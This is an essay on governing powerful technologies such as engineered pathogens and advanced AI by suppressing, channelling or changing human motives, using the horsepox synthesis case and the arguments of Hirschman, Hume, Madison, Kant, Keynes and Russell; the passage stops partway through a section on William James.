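# Suppressing or channelling human motives in the governance of powerful technologies

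## What it means to suppress, channel or change a motive

A transformative technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence, is one powerful enough to change how a whole civilisation lives, or to devastate it. People who want money, power or victory can do far more harm with such tools, and governments and scholars have tried or proposed four broad ways of dealing with this. Suppression leaves a motive as it is and blocks the harmful act by prohibition, surveillance or force. Channelling also leaves the motive alone, but uses incentives or rivals to direct it towards a safe or useful act. Motive change makes the motive itself weaker, stronger or different, through education, culture, drugs or genetic means. Access control restricts who may hold a dangerous tool, whatever their motives.

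### A company, a virus and a voucher

In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, made a live horsepox virus in the laboratory. Horsepox had probably died out in nature, and DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) note in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* that it is not a significant disease for humans. The work is worrying because it lowers the barriers to recreating a related virus, variola, which causes smallpox and which a worldwide vaccination campaign had wiped out by 1980.

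Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a small New York company, paid for the experiment because it hoped to profit from selling horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. It later pointed investors to a reward that Congress created in December 2016, some months after the team had made the virus. When the US drug regulator approves a medicine against a listed biological threat, the maker receives a voucher, which it may sell, for faster review of another drug. Tonix said that vouchers had sold for up to $125 million. The biosecurity scholar Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, thought the business plan was poor. He noted that the US government had said it did not want to fund a new smallpox vaccine, and that the voucher law was due to lapse in October 2023, years before a vaccine begun in 2017 was likely to win approval.

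Profit's influence on the choice of method is less clear. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a natural specimen. Evans said in NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) that the CDC would have supplied it for research, but that some forgotten restriction on the sample might later have hindered the sale of a vaccine. Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, said he had not known about the specimen and would not have wanted the synthesis if he had. Evans denied any personal gain from vaccine sales.

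Suppression would mean forbidding the experiment. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal money for work that recreates an extinct pathogen and could seriously harm society. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The ban would probably have covered the horsepox project if a federal agency had paid for it. But Tonix paid for it, the work took place in Canada, and according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by US entities needs further legislation. Koblentz had already recognised that a gap of this kind gives scientists who want to do the riskiest work a reason to look for private money. The ban also hinders harmless work. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, in a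 statement reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Channelling would put a price on the danger. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes that laboratories doing risky work either buy liability insurance or pay a public body a charge equal to the expected harm. Tonix would then have had to add that cost to the cost of synthesising horsepox, and using the natural specimen might well have been cheaper. If so, the company's desire for profit would have led it to use the specimen in the CDC's freezer. The voucher also channelled the profit motive, which Congress used to draw firms into biodefence. The law came too late to prompt the synthesis, but it gave Tonix another way to attract investors to a product that relied on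 a technique several experts begged the journal not to publish.

The nearest proposal for changing motives comes from Inglesby (2018), who argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that scientists need a new norm about experiments that increase pandemic risks. A norm can restrain a researcher simply because she fears her colleagues' contempt. It changes her motive only once she no longer wants to do the experiment, even where nobody would find out. The 2026 policy requires institutions to train researchers every year and to record who accepts the policy, but this record doesn't show what researchers want.

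Access control would limit who may hold the virus. The known stocks of variola are in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. For other listed pathogens, the U.S. Code defines "restricted persons", who include fugitives, unlawful drug users and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. None of this would have affected Evans, who sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research. Noyce and Evans (2018) themselves say in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that synthetic biology compromises the strategy of locking up the stocks.

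### The test, and the trouble with penalties

The approaches differ in what happens to the motive once a measure is in place. Suppression leaves the motive pushing towards the harmful act but puts something in the way. Channelling directs the motive towards a safe act. Changing the motive weakens it. Access control does not always fall into the same category, because a rule about who may open the freezer applies to people whatever their motives. Its distinguishing feature is that it sorts people into those who are allowed access and those who are not.

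The test also suggests where each approach may fail. Under suppression, people who still want to do what is forbidden will find gaps in the rules, such as private money or a foreign laboratory. Channelling works only while the payoffs favour safe conduct, and someone has to set them correctly. Weakening the motive removes the need for enforcement or incentives, but an outsider can hardly tell whether someone's motive has really changed or they are pretending.

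Penalties are hard to classify as either suppressing or channelling a motive. The U.S. Code's *Title 18*, the federal criminal law, sets 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million for anyone who makes or possesses variola, the smallpox virus, without official authority. Such a sentence works largely through fear, which is itself a motive. *Hirschman on the passions*, an essay on the economist Albert Hirschman's history of such ideas, includes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza's claim that an emotion yields only to an opposed and stronger one. On this view, every prison works by setting fear against greed, and the difference between suppressing and channelling seems to disappear.

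Outright bans with punishment count as suppression under this test. A man who leaves variola alone because he fears prison is still greedy, and his greed has not led him to anything safer, because fear has only outweighed it. A ban can also stop people who do not fear punishment, by force. The same law lets the Attorney General seek a warrant to seize dangerous agents. Prices, prizes, liability, bargains and deterrence between rivals count as channelling, because they leave the choice with the party concerned and change what that party stands to gain or lose.

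The line between suppressing and channelling a motive is partly a convention. Deterrence between nuclear states relies on fear, as prison does, but it counts as channelling because no authority stands above the rivals to forbid anything, and each decides for itself to hold back. A fine also becomes a price, whatever the statute calls it, when a large company budgets for it every year.

### Gain, domination and the motives for war

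Giambattista Vico, an Italian philosopher of the early eighteenth century, claimed that society turns three vices to use, making national defence out of ferocity, commerce out of avarice and politics out of ambition. The motives that matter for dangerous technology are similar: the wish for gain, the wish to dominate others, and the fear, hatred or love of glory that leads to war.

The desire for gain and the desire to dominate respond to different things. Gain comes in amounts, so a premium or a prize can shift decisions at the margin, and a firm like Tonix can compare one sum with another. Domination depends on rank, and two rivals cannot both come out on top even if both grow richer. A payment that would satisfy a merchant may only give a would-be ruler more resources to keep competing.

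Motives for war also differ from one another. A frightened state may stand down when inspectors show that its neighbour is not arming, while a state bent on conquest may use the same report to find weak points. Threats can restrain the conqueror but alarm the frightened state. Hatred is even harder to manage with payoffs, since a person who hates enough will accept a loss in order to inflict one. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limit in their own insurance scheme, which suits risks that come mainly from accidents. If terrorists used a published paper, establishing its authors' liability would take a long legal dispute, and the terrorists themselves would be uninsured.

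People seldom act from a single motive. Evans had a commercial partner, but he also told the WHO committee that he wanted to show that a pox virus could be recreated in practice. Vico's list omits curiosity and professional pride, and a measure aimed only at profit would not have affected them.

### Externality and equilibrium

Two ideas from economics explain why decent people with ordinary motives can still produce a dangerous result.

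An externality is a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the person acting. In 2007 poorly maintained drainage at Pirbright, a British research site, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock. As Farquhar and colleagues recount, the government paid for the compulsory slaughter, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any specific party had been negligent. Such harm can happen without ill will, because people who decide how much to spend on drains but don't pay for an outbreak will tend to spend too little.

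An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own. Suppose two countries each decide whether to charge laboratories for the risks they create. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if only some countries charge, research might move to places with poor risk management, though they expect many researchers to stay at the top laboratories anyway. The numbers below are invented, and each gives the net benefit to the country making the choice.

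| The country's choice | The other country charges | The other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories move easily: charge | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratories move easily: do not charge | 4 | 1 |
| Laboratories mostly stay: charge | 3 | 2 |
| Laboratories mostly stay: do not charge | 2 | 1 |

Where laboratories move easily, a country does better without the charge whatever the other does: it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other charges, and 1 rather than 0 if the other does not. Both therefore settle at 1, a bad equilibrium, since both would get 3 if both charged. Where laboratories mostly stay, a country does better with the charge whatever the other does, and both settle at 3. The governments in the lower half of the table reach this better result without being wiser or kinder than those in the upper half. Much channelling between rivals consists of finding a change that moves them from the first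 situation to the second.

### More damage, fewer people

The neglect that let an animal virus escape at Pirbright led to losses of livestock and money. The same neglect with a virus that spreads easily between people could kill people on every continent, and safeguards such as conscience and liability do not grow in proportion to the harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose argument 80,000 Hours summarises on its podcast page, argues that a researcher whose accident killed five people would feel extremely bad, but one whose accident killed 500 million could not feel 100 million times worse. Liability is limited by the money available to pay claims. Pielke's *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research* compares an estimated $16 trillion economic impact from Covid-19 with the $638 billion of capital in the whole reinsurance market in 2022, about a twenty-fifth as much. Farquhar and colleagues would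 therefore cap liability and leave the most extreme risks to regulators.

Powerful technology also reduces the number of people needed to cause a disaster. A conqueror once needed an army, and any soldier might refuse. The horsepox project needed two scientists, one willing company and about $100,000 worth of DNA, though it did need those particular scientists. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall judged in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that such work was technically hard and would remain so after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker.

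AI may weaken that protection. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to synthesise harmful pathogens (quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The funding ban of July 2026 nonetheless does not cover most purely computational research, and the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the field.

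As more people become able to cause a catastrophe, extreme motives matter more relative to the average one. If a million people had that ability, a measure that worked on 99.99 per cent of them would fail on a hundred. Some of these might belong to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. No financial incentive or threat that a government could plausibly use would deter them.

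### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can show what follows from a view of human nature. If Spinoza was right about the emotions, for instance, appeals to reason alone will restrain nobody. But argument by itself does not settle whether he was right, because that depends on what people are like. Formal models have a similar limit. In the table above, changing two of the eight assumptions about payoffs would be enough to alter a country's best reply, and the real payoffs cannot be worked out by algebra.

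Experiments provide stronger evidence about causes. If researchers randomly assign some people to face a fine and others not to, they can attribute a difference in behaviour between the groups to the fine. But the stakes are usually small, and the subjects are rarely generals or heads of laboratories, so it is hard to generalise from the results to a nuclear crisis.

Case histories show how real people acted when the stakes were real, but witnesses can disagree, as Evans and Lederman did about the CDC specimen. Nobody can rerun the project with compulsory insurance to see whether Tonix would still have paid for the synthesis. Statistical studies cover many cases, so the oddities of any one matter less, but wealth, alliances and many other things vary along with the factor being studied. Catastrophes are also rare, and the records are patchy. When the US government commissioned the firm Gryphon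 Scientific to assess risky virus research, the firm quantified the risk of accidents, with wide uncertainty because laboratories' failure records are incomplete, but described the benefits only in words.

The conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct and most recent evidence about advanced AI. But the record is short, and much of it comes from the parties whose motives are in question. A promise kept when it was easy to keep is also weak evidence of what its maker will do when a rival is ahead. Biology relies on self-reporting too. Under the US Government policy, researchers themselves attest that their work is not dangerous, and the review board may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year.

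## Philosophical arguments for using one motive to check another

Much of the case for channelling is older than the technologies it now concerns. Albert Hirschman told its history in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), which covers the political arguments people made for capitalism before it prevailed. European nobles had long treated glory as the highest pursuit. By the seventeenth century, after generations of religious and dynastic war, many writers no longer admired it, but they still needed a way to restrain the men who did. In a passage quoted in *Error or Amnesia*, a post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, Hirschman says capitalism spread partly because people were desperately searching for a way to avoid society's ruin.

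### Repressing, harnessing and opposing the passions

Hirschman sorted proposals for controlling the passions into three groups: repressing them by force, harnessing them for the public good, and using milder passions to check fiercer ones.

Augustine, a North African bishop of the early fifth century, blamed greed and the lust for domination on the fall of man. He thought that governments could not cure these vices and could only restrain their worst outbreaks by force. In *The City of God*, he observed that the early Romans had kept their greed and many other vices in check for the sake of one vice, the love of praise. He did not recommend this as a policy, but his observation contains the outline of the later theory that one motive can be used to check another.

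Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living without any common power and fighting over gain, safety and reputation. Nobody would be secure, because even the weakest could kill the strongest by trickery or with others' help. Hobbes concluded that they would agree to obey a sovereign strong enough to punish them all. As Hirschman noticed, this agreement already depends on one set of motives defeating another. The fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life have to overcome pride long enough to found the state, after which Hobbes relied on force.

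Repression is a flawed way to control people's passions because the sovereign who imposes it has passions too. He may be cruel, lax or foolish, and nobody has authority over him. Hirschman thought that finding a reliably good repressor was about as likely as people reforming because a philosopher told them to.

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor living in London, made the most scandalous case for harnessing vice. His poem *The Grumbling Hive* (1705) describes a rich colony of bees full of cheats and spendthrifts. The bees complain about dishonesty until Jove makes them all honest. Lawyers and locksmiths then have no work, nobody buys fine clothes, trade shrinks, and the few remaining bees retire to a hollow tree. Mandeville reprinted the poem in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) and argued that vanity and the taste for luxury give work to the poor. He later added that politicians must manage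 private vices skilfully to turn them into public benefits. Luxury is the only vice for which he worked out the argument at length.

Vico believed that divine providence turned vices to public use. Adam Smith explained the public benefit by trade and competition instead. In his example, a baker sells bread because he wants money, and other bakers limit what he can charge. Smith also made the idea respectable by calling the motive "interest" rather than "vice", which was Mandeville's word.

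Smith describes a warlord who terrorises the countryside with a private army. As Public Books' *B-Sides* retells the story, trade brings tempting goods within his reach, and he spends his soldiers' pay on a pair of diamond buckles. The unpaid men leave, and he is as vain as before but can no longer frighten anyone. Nobody intended this, but by indulging his vanity he has lost the means of violence.

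The story comes close to Hirschman's last group of proposals, which use one motive, called a countervailing motive, to check another. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, compared the method in 1605 to hunting one beast with another. David Hume gave it a psychological basis in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), arguing, much as Spinoza had, that only a contrary impulse can stop a passion. A countervailing motive needs to achieve less than a harnessed one. Mandeville had to show that vice produces something good, whereas a miser's greed is a sufficient check if it keeps him from going to war.

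### Why these writers chose the love of gain

In Augustine's account, the Romans used the love of praise to restrain other passions. Seventeenth-century writers wanted to restrain the love of praise itself, and they chose the love of gain to do it, partly because of how the word "interest" had developed. In 1638 the Duke of Rohan, a French soldier, wrote that princes command the people and interest commands princes. He meant a ruler's considered advantage of any kind. Over the following century the word came to refer more to money, but it still suggested prudence. Other people could predict what a man who followed his interest would do, so they could bargain with him.

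Hume thought that avarice affects everybody, at all times and in all places, whereas envy and revenge arise at intervals and are directed at particular people. Moralists had always condemned greed because it is insatiable. Hirschman showed how this insatiability came to be seen as an advantage, since a man who never has enough money will still want it tomorrow, and others can therefore predict his behaviour.

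The love of gain also seemed calm. Hume distinguished calm passions from weak ones, and held that a calm passion can be strong enough to overcome a violent one. A merchant intent on a fortune may let an insult pass because a duel would be bad for business. Samuel Johnson, the lexicographer, remarked in 1775 that a man has few more innocent ways to spend his time than getting money.

Johnson said this when the Atlantic slave trade was near its height. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog essay points to historians, from Eric Williams to Edward Baptist, who deny that dull, innocuous money-making can be separated from the passions of slave owners. This is a serious objection to the claim that the pursuit of gain is harmless, but it does little to weaken the claim that it is predictable. A planter could be calm and calculating because the people he exploited could not leave, and the law punished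 them if they resisted. Whether love of gain restrains violence seems to depend on whether the victims can make violence unprofitable.

### How trade could restrain a ruler

Montesquieu, a French magistrate, explained in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) how victims might protect themselves from plunder. Medieval kings and nobles had robbed Jewish merchants whenever they needed money. Montesquieu tells of one man who had a tooth pulled out each day for seven days and paid ten thousand marks of silver on the eighth. In his account, the merchants responded with the bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another city, which let them move wealth out of the country without a trace.

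A ruler who attacked the merchants would now find little to take, and would lose the trade that had filled his treasury. Montesquieu thought that rulers had therefore become more moderate than they had meant to be. Their passions still prompted them to be wicked, but they had an interest in behaving otherwise.

The argument requires that merchants' wealth be mobile and that the king expect to reign long enough to value their future tolls. Suppose a king can collect 10 a year in tolls from his merchants or seize their property. If their wealth is in land and warehouses worth 50, seizing it is profitable, because he gains 50 and the property keeps earning for its new owner. If their wealth is in bills, his soldiers find only 5 and the merchants leave. A king who expects to reign for another ten years would then give up 100 in tolls to get 5. But a king who expects to fall in three months would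 collect only 2.5 in tolls, so he gains more by robbing them even when their wealth is in bills.

Sir James Steuart, a Scottish economist, based his argument more on the fragility of trade than on its mobility. In his *Inquiry into the Principles of Political Oeconomy* (1767) he compared a modern economy to a watch, which breaks at once unless handled gently. Rulers encourage commerce because it makes them richer and stronger than their rivals. Once they depend on it, an arbitrary tax or confiscation damages the source of their own strength. Steuart called this the most effective bridle ever invented against the folly of despotism. He still wanted a skilled statesman to keep adjusting the watch, since he thought it often went wrong.

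Montesquieu extended the argument to relations between countries. He concluded that commerce naturally leads to peace, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one wanting to buy and the other to sell. Political scientists have since tested this claim statistically.

These writers also claimed that commerce changes people's motives, which is easy to confuse with their claim about costs. Samuel Ricard, a writer on trade quoted in The New York Review of Books, held in 1704 that commerce teaches people to be honest, prudent and reserved. *Homo Politicus* (2016), an essay on Hirschman's book, likewise describes the movement as an attempt to shape human motives by making material interests more prominent. Montesquieu's mechanism could work even if Ricard was wrong about manners, because the bill of exchange restrains a king without making him less greedy or violent.

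Hirschman wrote a history of what people expected from commerce. According to *Homo Politicus*, he thought the hope that gain would replace glory, and trade replace war, was too optimistic. He also explained that such hopes are hard to learn from because, when a society adopts an arrangement for a benefit that never arrives, those in power have good reason to forget that anyone promised it.

### Constitutions for knaves and devils

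Merchants can restrain a king by leaving, but most citizens stay. To protect those citizens, eighteenth-century writers proposed placing rival motives inside the government.

In his essay "Of the Independency of Parliament", Hume took up an old maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave who acts only from private interest. He did not believe that most people are knaves, and found it odd that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. His explanation was that people behave worse in groups. A private person fears disgrace, but a party man who cheats for his party can count on its approval. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest moves only a majority of members, the whole body acts as though nobody in it cared about the public. The maxim is therefore a rule for designing institutions, though experimenters have since asked whether treating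 people as knaves makes them behave like knaves.

Hume tested the maxim on the House of Commons, which controlled public money and could have stripped the Crown of its remaining powers but had not done so. He argued that the Crown had many well-paid offices to give away, and that enough members wanted them to keep the Commons from using its full strength. Admirers of the maxim tend to leave out that, in Hume's account, the Crown also had the help of honest and disinterested members, so self-interest was only part of his explanation.

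James Madison applied the idea to the United States in *Federalist* 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed constitution, where he argued that ambition must counteract ambition. Each branch of government needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need a personal reason to use them. They have that reason when their own standing depends on the powers of their office. They should also depend as little as possible on other branches for their appointment or salary. Madison expected the legislature to dominate, so he wanted to divide it into two houses chosen in different ways and strengthen the executive with a veto.

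Madison called these arrangements auxiliary precautions, because the main control on a government was its dependence on the people. In *Federalist* 55 he wrote that republican government presupposes more virtue than any other form.

Immanuel Kant stated the most extreme version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that even a nation of devils could design a constitution that works, provided that they were intelligent. Each devil needs common laws to survive, but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. The constitution must make their selfish inclinations block one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no such inclinations. Kant's argument requires that the devils want to survive, and the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may not.

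Someone must also apply the laws. Kant wrote in a 1784 essay that human beings need a master, and that this master is another human being who needs one too. He called this the hardest problem of all and expected only an approximate solution. Hobbes's sovereign raises the same problem. A constitution that divides power among rivals eases it only as long as no rival can defeat the rest.

### Decisive leads and irreversible errors

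These arguments work only if the rivals are roughly similar in strength, expect to keep dealing with each other, and can survive and correct their losses. These conditions were not always stated.

In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us but too weak to resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He wrote that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could hold no property against us. He thought Europeans had been tempted to see the peoples of the Americas in this way and had thrown off all restraint towards them.

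A country can use trade to coerce a weaker partner. Hirschman's first book, published in 1945, explained why Nazi Germany moved its trade away from wealthy countries and towards Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. According to The New York Review of Books, he concluded that Germany wanted economic and then political dominance over them. If a small country sends half its exports to a large one, and these make up only a hundredth of the large country's imports, a break in trade would be a disaster for the small country but only an inconvenience for the large one. The two countries depend on each other, as Montesquieu said, but only the large one can use the threat of a break to get its way.

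Alexander Hamilton described the effect of repeated dealings in *Federalist* 72, where he argued against barring presidents from re-election. A greedy president who knows he must leave office will take what he can while he is there. If he can hope for another term, he may settle for his regular salary because a scandal would prevent his re-election, so his desire for future income restrains his desire for immediate gain.

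A technology that gave one party a decisive lead could break both of these conditions, since the leader would have no retaliation to fear and might need nobody's future cooperation. Madison's remedy of dividing the strong and strengthening the weak would have to come before the leader used its advantage, because nobody could impose it afterwards. But a lead that rivals can close within a year is not decisive, because the leader still has to live with them. Such a leader is more like a president who hopes for re-election than one who is about to leave.

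Even a durable lead over outsiders would not remove every check. The leader would be a state or a company, whose officials, engineers and investors have ambitions of their own, and Hume's House of Commons shows how such private interests can restrain a body that nobody outside it could resist. Smith's warlord likewise lost his power when he stopped paying his men. But if machines replaced the soldiers and clerks, fewer people could stop him by refusing to serve. The merchants in Montesquieu's story would also be less able to restrain the king if he could earn his 10 a year without them.

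The remaining condition, that mistakes can be corrected, fails when an error is irreversible. Under Madison's constitution, a later Congress can repeal a bad law, and the successor of a king who ruins his merchants learns from the mistake. Rival motives make mistakes less frequent, and correction deals with the rest. Without correction, small risks add up. If a set of rivals has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe each year, its chance of avoiding one for fifty years is about 61 per cent.

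Deliberate attack is different, because a rival who foresees that an attack would destroy him too has the strongest reason to hold back. The prospect of total loss may therefore improve Montesquieu's mechanism, but it gives little protection against a leak or a false alarm that nobody chose. A ban or a locked freezer shares this weakness with channelling, because it would also have to work every time.

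### Is greed safer than the love of power?

Some writers have taken the old praise of gain further and argued that if somebody must hold dangerous power, it should be people who want money. The most famous modern statement of this view is in the last chapter of Keynes's *General Theory* (1936). Keynes argued that making money gives dangerous inclinations a comparatively harmless outlet, and that people without this outlet may turn to cruelty or the reckless pursuit of personal power. He thought it better for a man to "tyrannise over his bank balance" than over other people. Critics replied that wealth is a means of tyrannising over others, but Keynes claimed only that it is sometimes an alternative.

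Keynes thought that the inequalities of his day were larger than this argument could justify, and that people could play the same game for much lower stakes. Vernengo, in *Economic and Political Freedom*, describes the chapter as part of Keynes's effort to deal with unemployment and the unfair distribution of income and wealth. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog essay, Hirschman faulted Keynes for reviving an eighteenth-century idea without asking how it had fared since.

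C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, expressed a similar preference in an essay on punishment, which attacked officials who would treat criminals as patients and hold them until cured. He wrote that robber barons might be better rulers, because a baron's cruelty sometimes lets up and his greed may at some point be satisfied, while people who torment others for the victims' own good never stop, since their consciences approve.

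Tim Worstall applies Lewis's argument to AI in a post for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. He is responding to a Guardian passage warning that AI could concentrate economic power in the hands of a few billionaires and give private firms an advantage over governments. Worstall accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI will create vast new powers, and asks who should have them. He prefers "the money-crazed" because he thinks they will be content once they have their sports cars or a second yacht, while the power-mad, such as officials who make people register beehives and pet alpacas, will not leave anyone alone. He would therefore privatise all of AI.

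This argument has some merit. To make money, a company usually needs customers who are free to refuse, while an official can issue a compulsory licence without the rights holder's consent. People driven by conviction can also persist with a failing project after someone seeking profit would have given up.

But Worstall and Lewis reverse the older argument. Hume and his contemporaries trusted greed because it is never satisfied and so keeps a man steadily at his business, whereas Worstall trusts it because it can be satisfied. If he is right, greed will stop restraining an owner once he has all the yachts he wants, but the owner will still have the power that made him rich. He might then use it to satisfy other motives in some of the ways Keynes listed.

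Private ownership also doesn't ensure that the owners will be driven mainly by money. If control of AI carries vast power, people who want power have a reason to seek that control, whether by buying a company or by rising within one. An outsider would struggle to distinguish them from people who want money while both groups were still getting rich.

The Guardian's worry about firms and governments also raises the objection that enough wealth buys power. Hobbes had said that wealth is power, and Smith replied in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a great fortune directly brings only the power of purchasing, a command over the labour and goods on the market. It does not by itself bring civil or military office, though Smith allowed that it might provide the means of acquiring such office. How reassuring this is depends on what is for sale. The warlord spent his money on buckles at a time when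 keeping an army meant feeding it. If an owner's product could do the work of soldiers, police or propagandists, the gap between purchasing power and political power would be much narrower.

According to Hirschman, Smith also weakened the old argument that the desire for gain could check other passions. Smith thought that people seek riches mainly for the attention and respect that riches bring. If ambition and vanity both lead people to pursue money, the desire for gain no longer opposes those passions and so cannot check them.

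Two other critics worried that the pursuit of gain would make citizens less willing to defend their freedom. In his *Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson feared that people absorbed in private profit would value their country only for what it did for them, and that those afraid of losing their wealth would welcome a strong ruler. He warned that a state in which public business never interrupts commerce is closer to despotism than we tend to imagine. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, added in 1840 that people who ask nothing of their government except order are already slaves at heart. He thought such people would give up their rights voluntarily so that they could attend to business.

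Ferguson and Tocqueville argue that merchants may not mind a despot who leaves their money alone. This does not refute Montesquieu's argument that a king who robs his merchants loses his tolls. Hirschman shared Ferguson and Tocqueville's concern, and The New York Review of Books quotes his worry that a focus on gain could kill civic spirit and so open the door to tyranny. He also noted that industrial growth uprooted millions of people, and that those caught up in it sometimes became passionately angry, fearful and resentful. The calm pursuit of gain by some had therefore stirred up in others the passions it was supposed to quiet.

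Hirschman saw that rulers could also use Steuart's watch metaphor to justify repression. If the economy is too delicate for a clumsy king to touch, it is also too delicate for strikers, protesters and voters with rash demands, and a ruler can cite its fragility as a reason to silence them. The owners of a technology on which everyone depended could make the same argument against government regulation.

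## Philosophical arguments for changing human motives

Hume, Montesquieu and Madison hoped to govern greed and ambition without altering either. The First World War weakened that hope, because countries that had traded heavily with each other turned their chemical industries to making gas and explosives. In 1923 J. B. S. Haldane, a British biochemist, told a Cambridge discussion club that morality would have to adapt to such powers, and probably could. The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered that people would use science to serve their hatreds unless they became kinder, and he did not see how they would.

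### Haldane and the lessons of war

In *Daedalus*, Haldane answered the complaint that humanity with science is like a baby with a box of matches by arguing that people learn from disasters. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries, he argued, but nobody acted while any alternative remained. Then chemists and engineers made war so destructive that governments set up the League of Nations, which he regarded as one possible nucleus of a world state. He thought it might take another world war or two to convince the majority. He added that the fiercest nationalists had spent the last war well behind the front line, but would have no such safety in the next.

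Haldane also argued that morals must change because most virtues are a mean between two extremes, and how much of a quality is good depends on how much power people have. Resignation in an epidemic was a religious virtue when nobody could stop the disease, but became an offence once hygiene could. Patriotism did far more damage once patriots had better weapons. Haldane expected physiology to help with the adjustment by controlling the passions more directly than "fasting and flagellation", and by treating some perverted instincts that society dealt with by imprisonment. He also imagined voters using selective breeding to change the national character as quickly as they change institutions.

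However, morals can adapt in the wrong direction. Rubin (2005), in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, objects that people may come to accept what they once saw as evil, and so fail to notice that they are heading for ruin. He adds that on Haldane's view moral progress depends on risking catastrophe. Haldane admitted that after a war humanity might have to wait a couple of thousand years for another chance at world organisation, a delay he called negligible to a geologist, but this assumes that some people survive to learn from the mistake.

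### Russell's argument that science arms hatred

In *Icarus*, Russell (1924) compared humans to dogs, which inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is scarce and so overeat when it is plentiful. He argued that science had likewise changed human circumstances suddenly without changing human instincts, and that people fight too much as a result. He concluded that they would have to curb the instincts of power and rivalry artificially.

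Railways, telegraphs and cheap newspapers let leaders direct millions of people centrally, so private wishes count for less and national passions count for more. Russell thought this was a change for the worse. The French, for example, wanted their country to have a large population so that it could defeat its enemies, but they chose to have few children so that each would inherit more. Russell judged that such selfishness does less damage than "public spirit".

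Russell thought the love of gain was too weak to restrain these national passions, though the older writers would have expected it to. If businessmen cared most about money, he argued, the world's oil companies would combine and grow richer. They stayed divided because their owners were too rich to care about money and wanted to win. Two football teams could likewise score more goals by taking turns at an open net, but nobody would enjoy the match. He thought business rivalry had become tied to nations, and that ordinary citizens cheered for their own side without knowing what they were supporting.

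Later events weakened Russell's example of oil. In 1928 the heads of three of the largest oil companies met at Achnacarry Castle in Scotland and agreed to stop fighting over markets. The desire for gain can therefore overcome rivalry, at least between firms. But Russell had allowed for a few such agreements, and his argument depends only on the weaker claim that they are too rare to keep nations at peace.

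Russell held that the shared passions of nations are mainly hatred and rivalry towards other groups, so science does harm by giving nations more power to act on them. This conclusion would not hold if people were kinder, because science also makes kind impulses more effective. Without such kindness, he saw hope only in one group, perhaps the United States, coming to dominate the world. He expected its rule to be cruel at first. After it had put down the first half-dozen revolts, the losers would give up, and the rulers would grow less energetic and less tyrannical because they had nobody left to compete against.

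Russell later gave a good reason to doubt this. In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), he said that the experience of power greatly increases the love of it, and that autocrats become more tyrannical with time. A world government without rivals would give its rulers a great deal of that experience. Even in 1924 Russell was uneasy about the plan, and he ended by suggesting that the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

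Russell was confident that physiologists would find some way to control emotion. Scientists at the time attributed differences in emotional disposition largely to the glands, though Russell did not insist on that theory. He expected rulers to use such control to make their own children commanding and the children of workers obedient. The one difficulty he foresaw was keeping the workers ferocious towards foreign enemies, and he thought official science would overcome it.

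Russell imagined a secret society of physiologists kidnapping all the world's rulers on one day and injecting them with a substance to make them kind. But he thought people who knew how to produce kindness would not do so unless they were already kind. The physiologists would first have to inject themselves, since otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making army recruits more savage.

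This problem is less serious than Russell made it sound, because kindness comes in degrees. A moderately kind person may want to become kinder, as someone with a bad temper may want to become calmer. The problem is greater for rulers, who would have to give up a desire that brought them to power.

### Other outlets for aggression

Some writers thought it hopeless to try to remove aggression and wanted to redirect it. The best-known proposal was *The Moral Equivalent of War*, by the American philosopher William James (1910). James argued that modern people inherit their pugnacity and love of glory from warlike tribes that wiped out the peaceful ones. In his view, pacifists persuade nobody by describing the horrors of war, because the horror is part of the attraction, and they offer nothing to replace what people admire in soldiers, such as courage, obedience and the surrender of private interest.

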